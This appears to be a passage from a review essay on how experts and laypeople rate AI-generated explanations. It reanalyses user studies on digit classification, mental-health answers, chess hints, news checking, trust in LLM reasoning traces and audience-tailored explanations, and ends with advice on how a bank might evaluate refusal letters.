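Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, avoided the problem by using the same people as both experts and novices. They recruited 96 native English speakers from the US, the UK and Ireland and showed them how a neural network had classified handwritten digits. Half of the digits were Arabic numerals, which the participants had read since childhood, and half were unfamiliar numerals from Kannada, a language of southern India.

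Each explanation consisted of three similar digits from the network's training data. Participants saw 21 digits of each kind, of which the network had classified 12 correctly and 9 incorrectly. They rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the classification was correct and how helpful the explanation was.

| Rating | Familiar, network right | Familiar, network wrong | Unfamiliar, network right | Unfamiliar, network wrong |
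|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification is correct | 4.80 | 2.15 | 4.26 | 3.15 |
| Explanation is helpful | 4.77 | 3.49 | 4.37 | 3.71 |

Participants identified 77% of the network's errors on familiar numerals but only 43% on unfamiliar ones, although they spent about 15 seconds on each error in both cases. These percentages appear to leave out neutral ratings. Participants' helpfulness ratings fell by 1.28 points when the network was wrong about a familiar numeral and by 0.66 when it was wrong about an unfamiliar one, a statistically significant difference of 0.62. Trust in the system, which participants rated after each set, did not change significantly.

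Age, pay and motivation can't explain these results, because they were the same for both kinds of numeral. This study therefore counters the sceptic's objection and supports the view that experts catch faults. It doesn't show how large the effect would be for professionals, since a lifetime of reading numerals is very different from medical training. The unfamiliar numerals might also be harder to tell apart. Ford and Keane matched the two sets by a measure of visual similarity, but testing people who read Kannada would have been a better check.

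### Therapists and users who agreed

Wang and colleagues found that therapists and users didn't disagree about answers to mental health questions, so expertise doesn't always produce a gap. They took 90 questions from a public website where therapists answer people's questions, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1, all now obsolete. Each participant read three questions with both answers, and wasn't told that a model might have written any of the answers.

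Both groups judged whether each answer was clear, supportive and respectful, whether it addressed the question, and whether they liked it overall. The users rated the models' answers higher on all five questions for all three models, with every p-value below 10⁻⁷. The therapists also favoured the models on all five, and on a sixth question about whether the answer was professionally acceptable. Their p-values ranged from 0.0003 to 0.045, and only 3 of their 18 tests fell below the 0.001 threshold that Wang and colleagues used to allow for multiple tests.

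The therapists' results look weaker mainly because there were fewer therapists. On the clarity of GPT-4o's answers, for example, p was 8 × 10⁻⁸ among the 150 users. An equally strong preference among the 23 therapists would have given a p-value of about 0.02, and the actual value was 0.007. Wang and colleagues don't report average ratings, so D can't be calculated, but these p-values don't suggest that the therapists liked the models' answers less than the users did.

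This agreement fits the sceptic's view, since the gap disappeared when both groups answered the same questions. It is weaker evidence against the view that experts catch faults, because Wang and colleagues had checked that none of the answers contained harmful content. The therapists therefore had few serious faults to find, and judging whether an answer is clear or respectful takes no professional training. The answers written by therapists were also shorter and came from a public message board, where people may not write as carefully as they would to a client.

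The same participants responded very differently to another kind of question. About three quarters of users said they would rather get help from a human therapist than a chatbot, and only about a quarter of therapists would recommend chatbots even for general information. If Wang and colleagues had asked users only which answer they liked and therapists only whether they would recommend a chatbot, they would have found a large gap between the groups.

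### Findings that survive the objection

The sceptic's case is strongest against the medical comparisons that gave the two groups separate questionnaires. It also weakens some results from studies that asked both groups the same questions, such as the correctness ratings in Feustel and colleagues' study, on which raters hardly agreed, and the forced rankings in Ehsan and colleagues' study. Several findings still hold despite these objections.

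Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees the same three questions about the conclusions of scientific studies. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. One conclusion was "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", which doesn't specify how many people it applies to.

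Peters and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that laypeople would interpret the conclusions more broadly than scientists. Laypeople did judge the unqualified statements more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. Psychologists and biomedical researchers were more cautious than laypeople about how far findings applied, but experts from other fields did not differ clearly from laypeople. This suggests that knowledge of the subject mattered more than a higher degree. The evidence is limited, because the two groups from other fields had about 20 members each, and recruitment combined Prolific with mailing lists and personal contacts. The statements were also single conclusions rather than full explanations, although summaries for patients often consist of such sentences.

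The result of the preregistered neuroscience replication by Väth and colleagues also holds up against this objection, because they asked people at every level of expertise the same question. Han and colleagues' result from the butterfly task is even harder for the sceptic to explain, because a short lesson changed how the students judged explanations without changing their age or pay. The gap over Q-values that Cruz and colleagues found is too large to blame on a few unusual raters, though their experts rated their own expertise.

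Noise alone is also unlikely to explain these findings, because noisy ratings make a real difference harder to detect, yet the difference appears consistently. Study design probably accounts for much of the apparent gap in medicine, where researchers have often asked the groups different questions, but it doesn't account for the whole gap.

### A comparison worth trusting

A better study would give both groups the same texts and the same questions, and let them score each text separately. Some texts should contain errors that the researchers know about, as in Ford and Keane's study, so they can tell a harsh rater from a perceptive one.

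The questions should be specific, to leave less room for interpretation. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts who assessed cancer research disagreed completely on 7.7% of multiple-choice items, such as whether a sample was large enough, and on 19.8% of items that asked for a rating on a scale. Part of the difference may come from the number of possible answers.

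Raters should score content and language separately, which would help show whether laypeople mark down a stiff but correct template for its facts or its wording. This takes some training. In *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026), six physics education experts learned to score a student's grasp of the physics separately from the quality of the writing, and then applied both scales consistently when they independently scored eight explanations.

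Researchers should measure what each rater knows instead of relying on job titles. The survey in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) had 48 experts and 174 junior researchers rate research ideas and report how familiar they were with each topic, from 1 to 5. The experts averaged 3.15 and the juniors 2.81, so many of the experts can't have known the topics much better than the juniors. Each idea received about 3 ratings from experts but 21 from juniors, which makes the experts' averages noisier unless each expert is much more consistent than each junior.

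The best protection against differences in age, pay or strictness is to let each group be the experts on half of the material. Physicians and loan officers could both rate the same medical and loan explanations. The effect of expertise would then be

(physicians' medical − physicians' loan) − (loan officers' medical − loan officers' loan)

As with D, anything that lowers all of one group's scores by the same amount cancels out. Running the calculation separately for sound and faulty texts would show whether each group is harsher on everything in its own field or only on the mistakes.

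## Whether higher ratings go with better understanding and decisions

Even a flawless comparison of ratings would show only what people think of an explanation. An applicant can like a refusal letter and still not know why the bank turned her down. If laypeople gave higher ratings to explanations that helped them learn more and decide better, a developer could rely on those ratings and worry less about experts' objections. The three views of the rating gap differ on whether laypeople do this, and they predict different results in the same tests.

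| Test | If experts catch faults | If experts want a different text | If study design creates the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error is planted | Experts react, laypeople hardly do | The gap stays about the same | Both groups react alike |
| The text is made simpler | Lay ratings rise, whether or not laypeople learn more | Laypeople rate it higher and learn more, experts do neither | Both groups react alike |
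| Both groups answer the same reliable question | A gap remains only for faulty texts | A gap remains even for sound texts | The gap nearly disappears |

Testing these predictions requires a measure that doesn't depend on readers' opinions of the text. Researchers mainly check whether readers can predict the model's next output, whether they notice a planted error, and whether they accept the system's advice when it is right but not when it is wrong.

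### Predicting the model's next output

In a forward simulation test, people study a model's decisions with explanations and then predict its decisions in new cases. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to find out whether more correct explanations produce better understanding. Their 200 participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, saw curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve varied randomly, apart from a peak (class A) or valley (class B) added to one short stretch. A coloured band marked the part that the AI had supposedly used. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then classified 20 more without it.

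Baer and colleagues didn't use a real AI, so they knew which stretch mattered and could misplace the band by an exact amount. When the band was in the right place, participants predicted 69.0% of the classifications correctly. When it overlapped 85% with the right stretch, they predicted 62.5%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.059). At 70% and 55% overlap, they predicted 54.4% and 52.5%, hardly better than guessing. More correct explanations therefore helped, but reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made little further difference.

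Ratings fell much less than performance. With fully correct explanations, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap, although almost nobody in those two groups could have worked it out.

Baer and colleagues also compared each person's ratings with the same person's predictions. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43 when explanations were fully correct, and mostly near zero otherwise. They conclude that ratings went with understanding only when the explanations were correct, but this is less certain than it sounds. Pure guessing on 20 curves would give the scores a standard deviation of

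√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11

The actual figures were 0.131 and 0.125 in the two groups with the worst explanations, so most of the differences between people in those groups were due to luck, which no rating could have tracked. The group with 85% overlap is a better test because its scores varied more (0.179). Most correlations in that group were also near zero, but a weak correlation could easily go undetected with 51 people.

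Correct predictions also don't always show understanding. In the group with fully correct explanations, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, but only 12 could say that the AI looked for peaks and valleys. Nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. These 11 may have learned to use the band without working out the rule, or they may have been unable to put it into words.

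People may also learn to read the explanation without learning anything about the model. *CoAX* (2026), a study of 335 people, checked for this by testing them on 18 cases with the explanation in view and 18 without it. The researchers excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so the study provides little evidence about the readers who struggle most with explanations.

A test can also lower people's opinion of their own understanding. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave non-technical users an interface based on SHAP and found that the users thought they understood the AI less well after being tested.

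This makes it hard to interpret studies that collected only ratings. Truss and colleagues added text by GPT-5.6 Sol to technical charts, which raised perceived understanding and increased trust in the model's predictions by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. In their statistical analysis, perceived understanding accounted for 0.24 points of that gain in trust, but they did not test whether people actually understood more.

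The text may also have raised readers' trust in the predictions without helping them understand the chart. Truss and colleagues had told the model to end by saying how the chart helps users and to mention any gains in accuracy. One explanation included the claim that such charts had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

### Chess hints that explained nothing

Having people do a task on their own shows more directly whether an explanation taught them anything. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with chess puzzles. Workers on Mechanical Turk practised on up to ten puzzles, and a computer assistant recommended the best move whenever they made a wrong one. One group got only the recommendation. Another also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third got an actionable explanation, such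 as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which names a tactic the player can use again. All three groups then tried five puzzles without help.

The score for a puzzle was 1 / √(moves × seconds), so it rewarded both speed and accuracy.

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

Each puzzle took at least two moves, so a score of 0.129 corresponds to a perfect solution in about 30 seconds, and a score of 0.102 to a perfect solution in about 48 seconds. The group with actionable explanations did significantly better on the test than the group with empty ones (p = 0.024).

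However, the three groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their satisfaction with the practice, their satisfaction with the assistant, or how well it explained its moves (p = 0.50, 0.85 and 0.21). If anything, the actionable explanations got lower ratings for how well they explained the moves. A developer who relied on these ratings would have had no reason to choose the explanations that helped people learn.

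People given actionable explanations did not clearly do better than people given none, so the evidence that these explanations taught people anything comes from the comparison with empty ones. With about 30 responses per group, the survey could also have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts, mostly because people had given up or tried moves at random, but they kept about 56% of the attempts in each group, so the exclusions probably didn't favour any group.

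A score like this also measures only what people learned about chess and leaves out what they learned about the assistant, which is part of what an explanation is for. A careful player who takes two minutes also gets a low score. Shymanski and colleagues have since begun asking players to name the tactic as well.

### Preferring the format that works less well

Laypeople can even prefer the worse format. Delarue and colleagues report that lay users in a 2021 study by Szymanski and colleagues did better with explanations in words than with visual ones. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, a later paper by Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, adds that the same laypeople could prefer complex explanations to simpler ones even though they misread the complex ones. This problem is more serious than the one in the chess study, because a developer who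 followed users' preferences would have picked a format that misled them.

One solution is to combine text and charts. For the later paper, researchers compared text, a chart and a combination of both in an app for people with chronic pain. The 262 participants strongly preferred the combination, but they rated the three formats about the same on everything except usefulness. The researchers did not test whether participants understood the combination better. *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (2025) tested performance with diagrams that show how probabilities depend on one another. People did better with verbal, visual or combined explanations than with the standard display, so charts are not always a bad choice for laypeople.

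In nine experiments with 6,698 laypeople, Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon can make a scientific explanation more satisfying while making it harder to understand (*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*). Laypeople can therefore prefer a text that is too hard, as well as one that is too easy.

### Journalists and crowdworkers checking the news

Unlike these studies, *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared laypeople with domain experts, using 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Participants judged how truthful eight news items were, first on their own and then after seeing a truthfulness score from what appeared to be an AI system. The researchers deliberately had the system call one true item fake and one fake item true.

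Some participants saw only the system's score. Others also saw a readability grade and highlights marking emotional language and claims worth checking. The rest saw the score with a short free-text explanation. People wrote the explanations and chose the highlights, so the results don't depend on an obsolete model, but the explanations and highlights may be better than a real system would have produced.

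With the system's help, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, while the journalists' rose only from 88% to 89%. The journalists were significantly more accurate than the crowdworkers when both saw highlights (p = 0.02), but not when both saw free text (p = 0.32).

Schmitt and colleagues conclude that free text brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level. That may be true, but only ten journalists saw the free text, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The gap wasn't significant with the score alone either (p = 0.06). Comparing crowdworkers who saw free text with those who saw only the score would give better evidence.

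Crowdworkers and journalists both rated the system more useful when it came with an explanation, whether highlights or free text. The crowdworkers may also have made better decisions with free text, but they did not clearly do so with highlights. Neither kind of explanation made a noticeable difference to the journalists' accuracy. They were already right most of the time and had little room to improve, but their higher ratings still gave a false impression of how much the explanations helped them. Experts' ratings of usefulness can therefore be as poor a guide as laypeople's to whether an explanation improves decisions.

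The journalists also rated the bare score lower than the crowdworkers did for usefulness (p < 0.01), understandability (p = 0.02) and trust (p = 0.03). With free text, the groups did not differ clearly on any of the three. Ehsan and colleagues found the same pattern among AI students, rather than domain experts: the students gave lower ratings to a robot that gave no reasons. Only eight journalists saw the bare score, though, so the result needs repeating.

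The two groups' behaviour differed most clearly on the planted errors. Both followed the system less when it was wrong, but the crowdworkers still followed it much more than the journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues also report that free-text explanations led people, especially crowdworkers, to rely on the system too much. The version that may have helped laypeople most therefore also made them more likely to accept the system's mistakes.

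Planted errors only test whether people notice the kinds of mistake researchers thought of. Both of these errors were on items that were clearly true or clearly fake, and subtler mistakes might have fooled the journalists too. A reader who rejects all advice would catch every planted error, so researchers also need to check what people do with correct advice.

### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

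Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but usually not enough to solve the problems in the study. The problems came from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that others have since surpassed. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

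The study had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the model's answer. The second also saw its reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model wrote these arguments afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rated helpful |
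|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

People rated the argument for the answer "helpful" most often, and it led them to accept the most wrong answers. They accepted the fewest when they saw both sides. The 11-point difference between these two formats could be due to chance, because its standard error is about 7 points even if every judgement was independent.

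In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's claim that traces make people accept more answers whether they are right or wrong. Overall, people who saw the trace judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw both sides.

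Splitting the results by whether participants found the trace helpful shows the problem with traces. Participants rated the trace helpful for 113 of the 200 answers. They accepted 98 of those 113 answers (86.7%), and 43 of the accepted answers (43.9%) were wrong. They judged 63 of the 113 correctly (55.8%). Of these 63, 55 were right answers they accepted (98 − 43), so the other 8 were wrong answers they rejected. The group therefore contained 51 wrong answers (43 + 8). The same steps give the other column.

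| Reasoning trace | Rated helpful | Not rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 55 of 62 (89%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 43 of 51 (84%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When people found the trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they didn't find it helpful. A "helpful" rating was weak evidence that an answer was right, because people gave it to 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones, which raised the odds by a factor of only 1.2.

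Participants judged the answer before they rated the explanation, so they may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer. The result therefore doesn't prove that finding a trace helpful made people gullible. Either way, the ratings mostly reflected whether participants believed the answer.

Ratings were more informative when people saw arguments for both sides. By the same calculation, when people found those arguments helpful, they accepted 73% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones; when they didn't, they accepted about half of each. How well ratings go with decisions may therefore depend on whether the explanation gives readers any reason to doubt the answer.

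The comparison also depends on how often the system is wrong. Half the answers in this study were wrong, which gives a large advantage to explanations that make people more sceptical. If w is the share of wrong answers, the share of answers people judge correctly is

(1 − w) × (right answers accepted) + w × (1 − wrong answers accepted)

Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study. They would judge 72% of its answers correctly if they saw only the argument for the answer, but 67% if they saw arguments on both sides, because they would reject more right answers. The one-sided argument would do better whenever the system was wrong less than about 36% of the time. A developer might still prefer to show both sides if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it often does in medicine.

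A reader who accepts the right answers also may not have understood the explanation, since she may already know the subject. Without an explanation, participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the model's answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve it. This resembles a comparison between experts and laypeople and fits the view that knowledge helps people catch faults. But the problems people said they knew were probably easier, and there may have been few of them.

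### Which predictions hold up

The results for planted errors favour the view that experts catch faults. Journalists went along with wrong scores less often than crowdworkers, and participants in Ford and Keane's study noticed more errors on familiar numerals than on unfamiliar ones. If study design created most of the gap, both groups should have reacted alike. However, in both studies the error was in the system's decision. Baer and colleagues did put errors in the explanation, but they had no expert group and designed their task so that prior knowledge couldn't help. It is still unclear how much better experts are at noticing that an explanation misdescribes a sound decision.

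The predictions about simpler texts have less support. Experiments on jargon show that laypeople's ratings don't reliably rise when a text gets simpler, and even when ratings do rise, laypeople may not learn more. That counts against the prediction that they learn more from whatever they prefer. The prediction about experts is almost untested outside the classroom. In classrooms, experiments on the expertise reversal effect found that extra guidance can hold advanced learners back. Explanations didn't reduce the journalists' accuracy, but eight short news items were unlikely to reveal such an effect. No study here gave both experts and laypeople an original text and a simpler version and then tested what each group had learned.

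The journalists and crowdworkers answered identical questionnaires and still gave different ratings to a score shown without an explanation. The items in each questionnaire correlated well with one another (Cronbach's alpha above 0.7), though this doesn't show that different raters agreed. The gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that study design creates nearly all of the difference between expert and non-expert ratings, but the researchers also recruited the two groups differently. It fits the view that experts want something different from an explanation at least as well as the view that they catch faults, because most of the scores were correct but came without a reason.

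## Deciding whom an explanation is written for

A bank that has to send a refusal letter tomorrow must choose a text before researchers settle why experts and laypeople rate explanations differently. Each of the three views implies a different way of choosing.

Letting experts choose could help the bank catch faults that others miss, but experts also object to things that aren't faults, such as plain sentences they find redundant or true claims that surprise them. If the bank gave way to every objection, it would end up with a letter written for loan officers.

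A panel of applicants could easily pick a letter from the bank that is pleasant to read but wrong. Laypeople rated inaccurate medical answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and chess players were no more satisfied with hints that taught them something than with other hints. If experts merely want a different text, the bank should let applicants choose, since they have to use it.

If study design creates much of the gap, the bank should fix its questionnaire before acting on anyone's ratings. But even if a perfect survey showed that loan officers rate the letter 0.8 points lower than applicants do, the bank would still have to decide whose opinion should count. It would also keep sending the old letter while it fixed the questionnaire.

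### Giving each group the question it can answer

These recommendations conflict only if one group has to judge everything. A good explanation must be true, and its intended readers must be able to understand and use it. Experts are better placed to judge whether it is true, but only the intended readers can show whether they understood it, so in most cases the bank should divide the work between them.

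Checking whether the loan letter is true takes more than one kind of expert. A loan officer can confirm that 48 months is unusually long for such a loan, but only someone with access to the model's records can confirm that the loan's length weighed most in the decision. The applicant can check the facts about herself.

Applicants should show that they understand the letter, because their own opinion of how well they understand it is a poor guide. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 149 people worked with a system that flagged toxic online comments and highlighted the words that had counted most. They then rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered 12 questions about how the system worked. The correlation between the rating and the test score was 0.01. A single rating is a rough measure, which lowers any correlation, but people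 who felt they understood the system evidently did no better on the test.

The bank could instead give test readers the letter and ask what they would change before applying again. Its experts could then enter those changes into the model to see whether the decision would be different. That way, both readers and experts help judge whether the letter is useful. The experts' check matters more in medicine, since a patient can understand a text perfectly and still draw a dangerous conclusion from it.

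Experts should review an explanation first, because there is little point in testing how well readers understand something false. If readers then struggle and the writer simplifies the text, experts have to check it again. New wording can introduce errors, as when the diabetes system changed "glycated haemoglobin" to "blood sugar test". Experts should point out claims they think are false and information they think is missing, and leave the style to the reader test.

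The division is less useful when the intended reader is an expert, such as an engineer looking for a fault in the model. The expert can answer both questions herself, but she should still answer them separately. The AI students who admired a robot's unreadable numbers might have been less impressed if someone had asked them to predict its next move.

### What an average conceals

A developer might prefer to ask both groups and average the results. These invented scores show what goes wrong:

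| Letter | Truth, judged by experts | Understanding, shown by readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but false | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| True but unreadable | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Mediocre on both | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The letters have the same average score, even though one has factual errors and another is hard to understand. A good score on one question also can't make up for a bad score on the other. Clear wording makes a false letter worse, because more people will understand it and act on it. It is better to require a minimum score on each question than to average them.

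A pooled average also depends on how many people the developer recruits from each group. In the study by Feustel and colleagues, GPT's feature-importance answers averaged 2.35 for correctness over 20 expert ratings and 3.29 over 35 lay ratings, which gives a pooled average of 2.95. With ten times as many lay ratings at the same average, the pooled figure would rise to 3.24 for the same answers.

### Applying a pass mark

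The same study can show how the division of labour would work. Suppose a developer tests a type of GPT answer on lay readers only if the AI experts rated it at least 4 out of 5 for correctness. "Domain knowledge" here means background information about loans or diabetes.

| Type of answer | GPT, expert average | Template, expert average | What happens to GPT's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | 4.60 | 4.52 | Goes on to lay testing |
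| Example-based | 4.20 | 4.60 | Goes on to lay testing |
| Counterfactual | 3.68 | 4.49 | Developer corrects or replaces it |
| Feature importance | 2.35 | 4.55 | Developer corrects or replaces it |

Errors in feature importance may be easier to correct than errors in the counterfactual answers. GPT sometimes reversed the effects, so the developer could label each input as counting for or against the applicant. The counterfactual errors were subtler. According to Feustel and colleagues, GPT sometimes added assumptions or dropped a condition that had to hold for the decision to change. Until the developer fixes those errors, a template with the right figures is safer.

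The templates would need to be tested with laypeople too. All four types pass with the experts, but laypeople rated the counterfactual templates only 3.17 for correctness. Testing what laypeople had understood would be more informative than that score.

The outcome depends heavily on the pass mark:

| Pass mark | GPT answers that go on to lay testing |
|---|---|
| 2.35 or lower | All four types |
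| Above 2.35, up to 3.68 | All except feature importance |
| Above 3.68, up to 4.20 | Domain knowledge and example-based |
| Above 4.20, up to 4.60 | Domain knowledge only |
| Above 4.60 | None |

The right mark depends on how much risk of error is acceptable, so it should be higher for diabetes than for book recommendations. Nothing in the data makes 4 the right choice. A mark of 4.5 would reject even the counterfactual templates, and anything above 4.6 would reject every template and every GPT answer. The developer should set the mark before seeing the scores, to avoid the temptation to pick one that lets a favourite text pass.

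These averages are an unreliable basis for any decision, because the experts hardly agreed about correctness. Krippendorff's alpha was below zero for three of the four types and 0.30 for feature importance. We can be fairly confident that the feature-importance answers failed, since their average was so low and the experts agreed about them most. But a different panel might easily have rated the counterfactual answers above 4 or the example-based ones below it.

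An average can also hide one bad answer among several good ones. If experts give four answers 4.75 each and a fifth answer 2, the average is 4.2 and the whole type passes, even though the person who receives the fifth answer gets a bad one. A pass mark is suitable for choosing between ways of producing explanations, but any confirmed error in an answer is reason enough to correct it.

### One text, layers or separate versions

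A letter that works for the applicant may still lack what the loan officer and the engineer need. If the bank put everything into one text, experts would have only one text to check, and an applicant who called the bank could discuss the same sentences with the loan officer. But each addition for the engineer would make it harder for the applicant to find the two reasons that matter to her.

A layered text starts with a short explanation and gives more detail on request. The applicant might first see the main reasons, then open a page with the figures, and then ask for the technical record. The bank doesn't have to guess how much she knows, because she decides how far to read. But she might stop too early, so anything that could change what she does should be in the first layer, however technical the subject is. Experts also have to check that the layers agree, since a simplified summary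 can contradict the details beneath it.

Separate versions make most sense when readers have different jobs and the writer knows who they are, as in the mortgage study with one explanation for loan officers and another for consumers. But the bank has to check each version for truth and test it on its own set of readers, then do both again whenever the model changes. That quickly becomes expensive if the bank wants a version for every kind of applicant.

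The study by Nimmo and colleagues suggests that such fine divisions may not be worth the effort. They recorded each participant's age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness to new ideas clearly predicted the score on the understanding test, and all eight characteristics together explained about 10% of the variation. In one analysis, the effect of age was 0.065 points per year, so a 20-year difference would mean about 1.3 points out of 15. More open participants scored slightly lower, but the researchers warn that their short questionnaire measures openness poorly.

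The researchers conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that designers should concentrate on broad groups such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators. This is consistent with the case for separate letters to loan officers and applicants. The study doesn't show that expertise is unimportant, because participants rated their experience with AI at only 3.15 out of 10 on average, and none rated it above 6. Everyone also saw the same kind of explanation, so the study could not show whether older participants would have done better with a version designed for them.

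### Whether models can write for a chosen reader

Language models make it easy to produce separate versions of an explanation, but the versions are only useful if they suit their intended readers. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-WHY*, tested whether they do, using GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They collected 13,392 questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and had the model answer each one for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education.

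In one experiment, people took the role of a teacher and read GPT-4's answers to 400 of the questions. Three people judged which level each answer was written for, and the majority picked the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

For comparison, the researchers collected texts from the web for 40 questions. They looked for elementary texts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, high-school texts on blogs and general websites, and graduate texts in research papers. The collected texts matched their intended level 79% of the time. The comparison favours them somewhat, because two researchers chose each text with its level in mind and a journal passage is easy to recognise.

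GPT-4 did poorly even without the comparison. People thought most of its texts were for high-school readers. On a standard reading-ease scale, where higher scores mean easier texts, its elementary texts averaged 54, its high-school texts 46 and its graduate texts 35. A score of 54 usually corresponds to the last years of high school, so the elementary texts were too hard for their intended readers. Three smaller models had similar trouble, and one of them wrote at nearly the same difficulty for everyone.

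In a second experiment, adults with different levels of education read answers to 40 questions as learners. Each person started with a text at a random level. Those who found nothing new in it got the next harder text, and those who found something new but couldn't connect it to what they knew got the next easier one. A text counted as informative if it contained a new idea that readers could connect to what they already knew.

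For people with graduate degrees in physics, GPT-4 produced an informative text at their own level for only 19% of the questions. Across all groups, its texts were about 20% less informative, in relative terms, than the collected ones. Joshi and colleagues used only GPT-4 texts that the "teachers" in the first experiment had judged to match their intended level, so a mismatch the "teachers" had already noticed can't explain these results.

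The 19% result is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers had removed highly specialised questions. A physicist therefore often knew the answer already, and a text that told her nothing new counted as a failure however good it was. This can't fully account for the result, since the collected texts did better. But novelty is a strange requirement for many explanations, and both groups in the survey by Liao and colleagues ranked it near the bottom of their lists.

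Moving readers to an easier or harder text is close to what a layered explanation does, and it means a reader whose level was misjudged can still get a text that suits her. This is a reason to try layers, but the experiment did not compare moving readers with giving everyone a single text, so it does not show that layers work.

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, April 2026) used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has also since replaced. The model wrote 72 explanations of plans that divided work between robots and people, half for a building site and half for a farm. Each explanation was meant for AI experts, finance or administrative staff, or non-experts. Five computer scientists then tried to identify the intended readers of each one, and could answer "unsure".

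They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm. Texts for non-experts were the hardest to recognise, at 36.7% and 23.3%. The figures for the three audiences average only about 45% and 57%, lower than the overall rates, perhaps because the overall rates leave out "unsure" answers.

Part of the confusion comes from the study's design. The researchers combined every audience with every tone, so half of the texts for non-experts came from instructions to be precise, technical and formal. A computer scientist who thought one of these was written for experts was making a reasonable judgment. The result also doesn't show whether a farmer would have understood the plan, because guessing whom a text is for doesn't test whether that person understands it.

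The same researchers let 32 people choose the level of detail, tone and format they wanted, then gave them a new explanation to match. Across 192 pairs of before-and-after ratings, 85 ratings rose, 53 fell and 54 stayed the same. That is a modest gain for texts that readers had specified themselves, and it is hard to interpret because people first rated how appropriate the original text was, then whether the new one was better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that readers know in advance which explanation will suit them.

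### Language models as stand-in readers

Testing with people takes time, so a developer might ask a language model to judge a text as an applicant or a physician would. Two projects from 2025 tried to make these judgements more reliable by giving the model a list of criteria for each audience.

In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 43,880 explanations that ten models had written for the public or for experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 then judged them using different criteria for each audience. Both sets included accuracy, but the public's added simple language, brevity, examples and practical advice, while the experts' added technical terms, depth, criticism and references. The model judges agreed with human annotators more closely on texts for the public than on texts for experts.

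The annotators worked from the same criteria, so this agreement shows that a model can apply the criteria much as a person does, but not that the criteria describe what the audience needs. The assumption that experts want jargon is also doubtful, since the AI experts who compared explanations of book recommendations found a plain sentence more usable than a technical chart.

The accuracy scores have a similar weakness. DeepSeek-V3's average fell from 4.72 on texts for the public to 3.41 on texts for experts, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that models make more factual errors when they write for experts. But the judges measured accuracy against definitions from Wikipedia and a dictionary, so a careful expert text could lose points just for departing from the usual definition.

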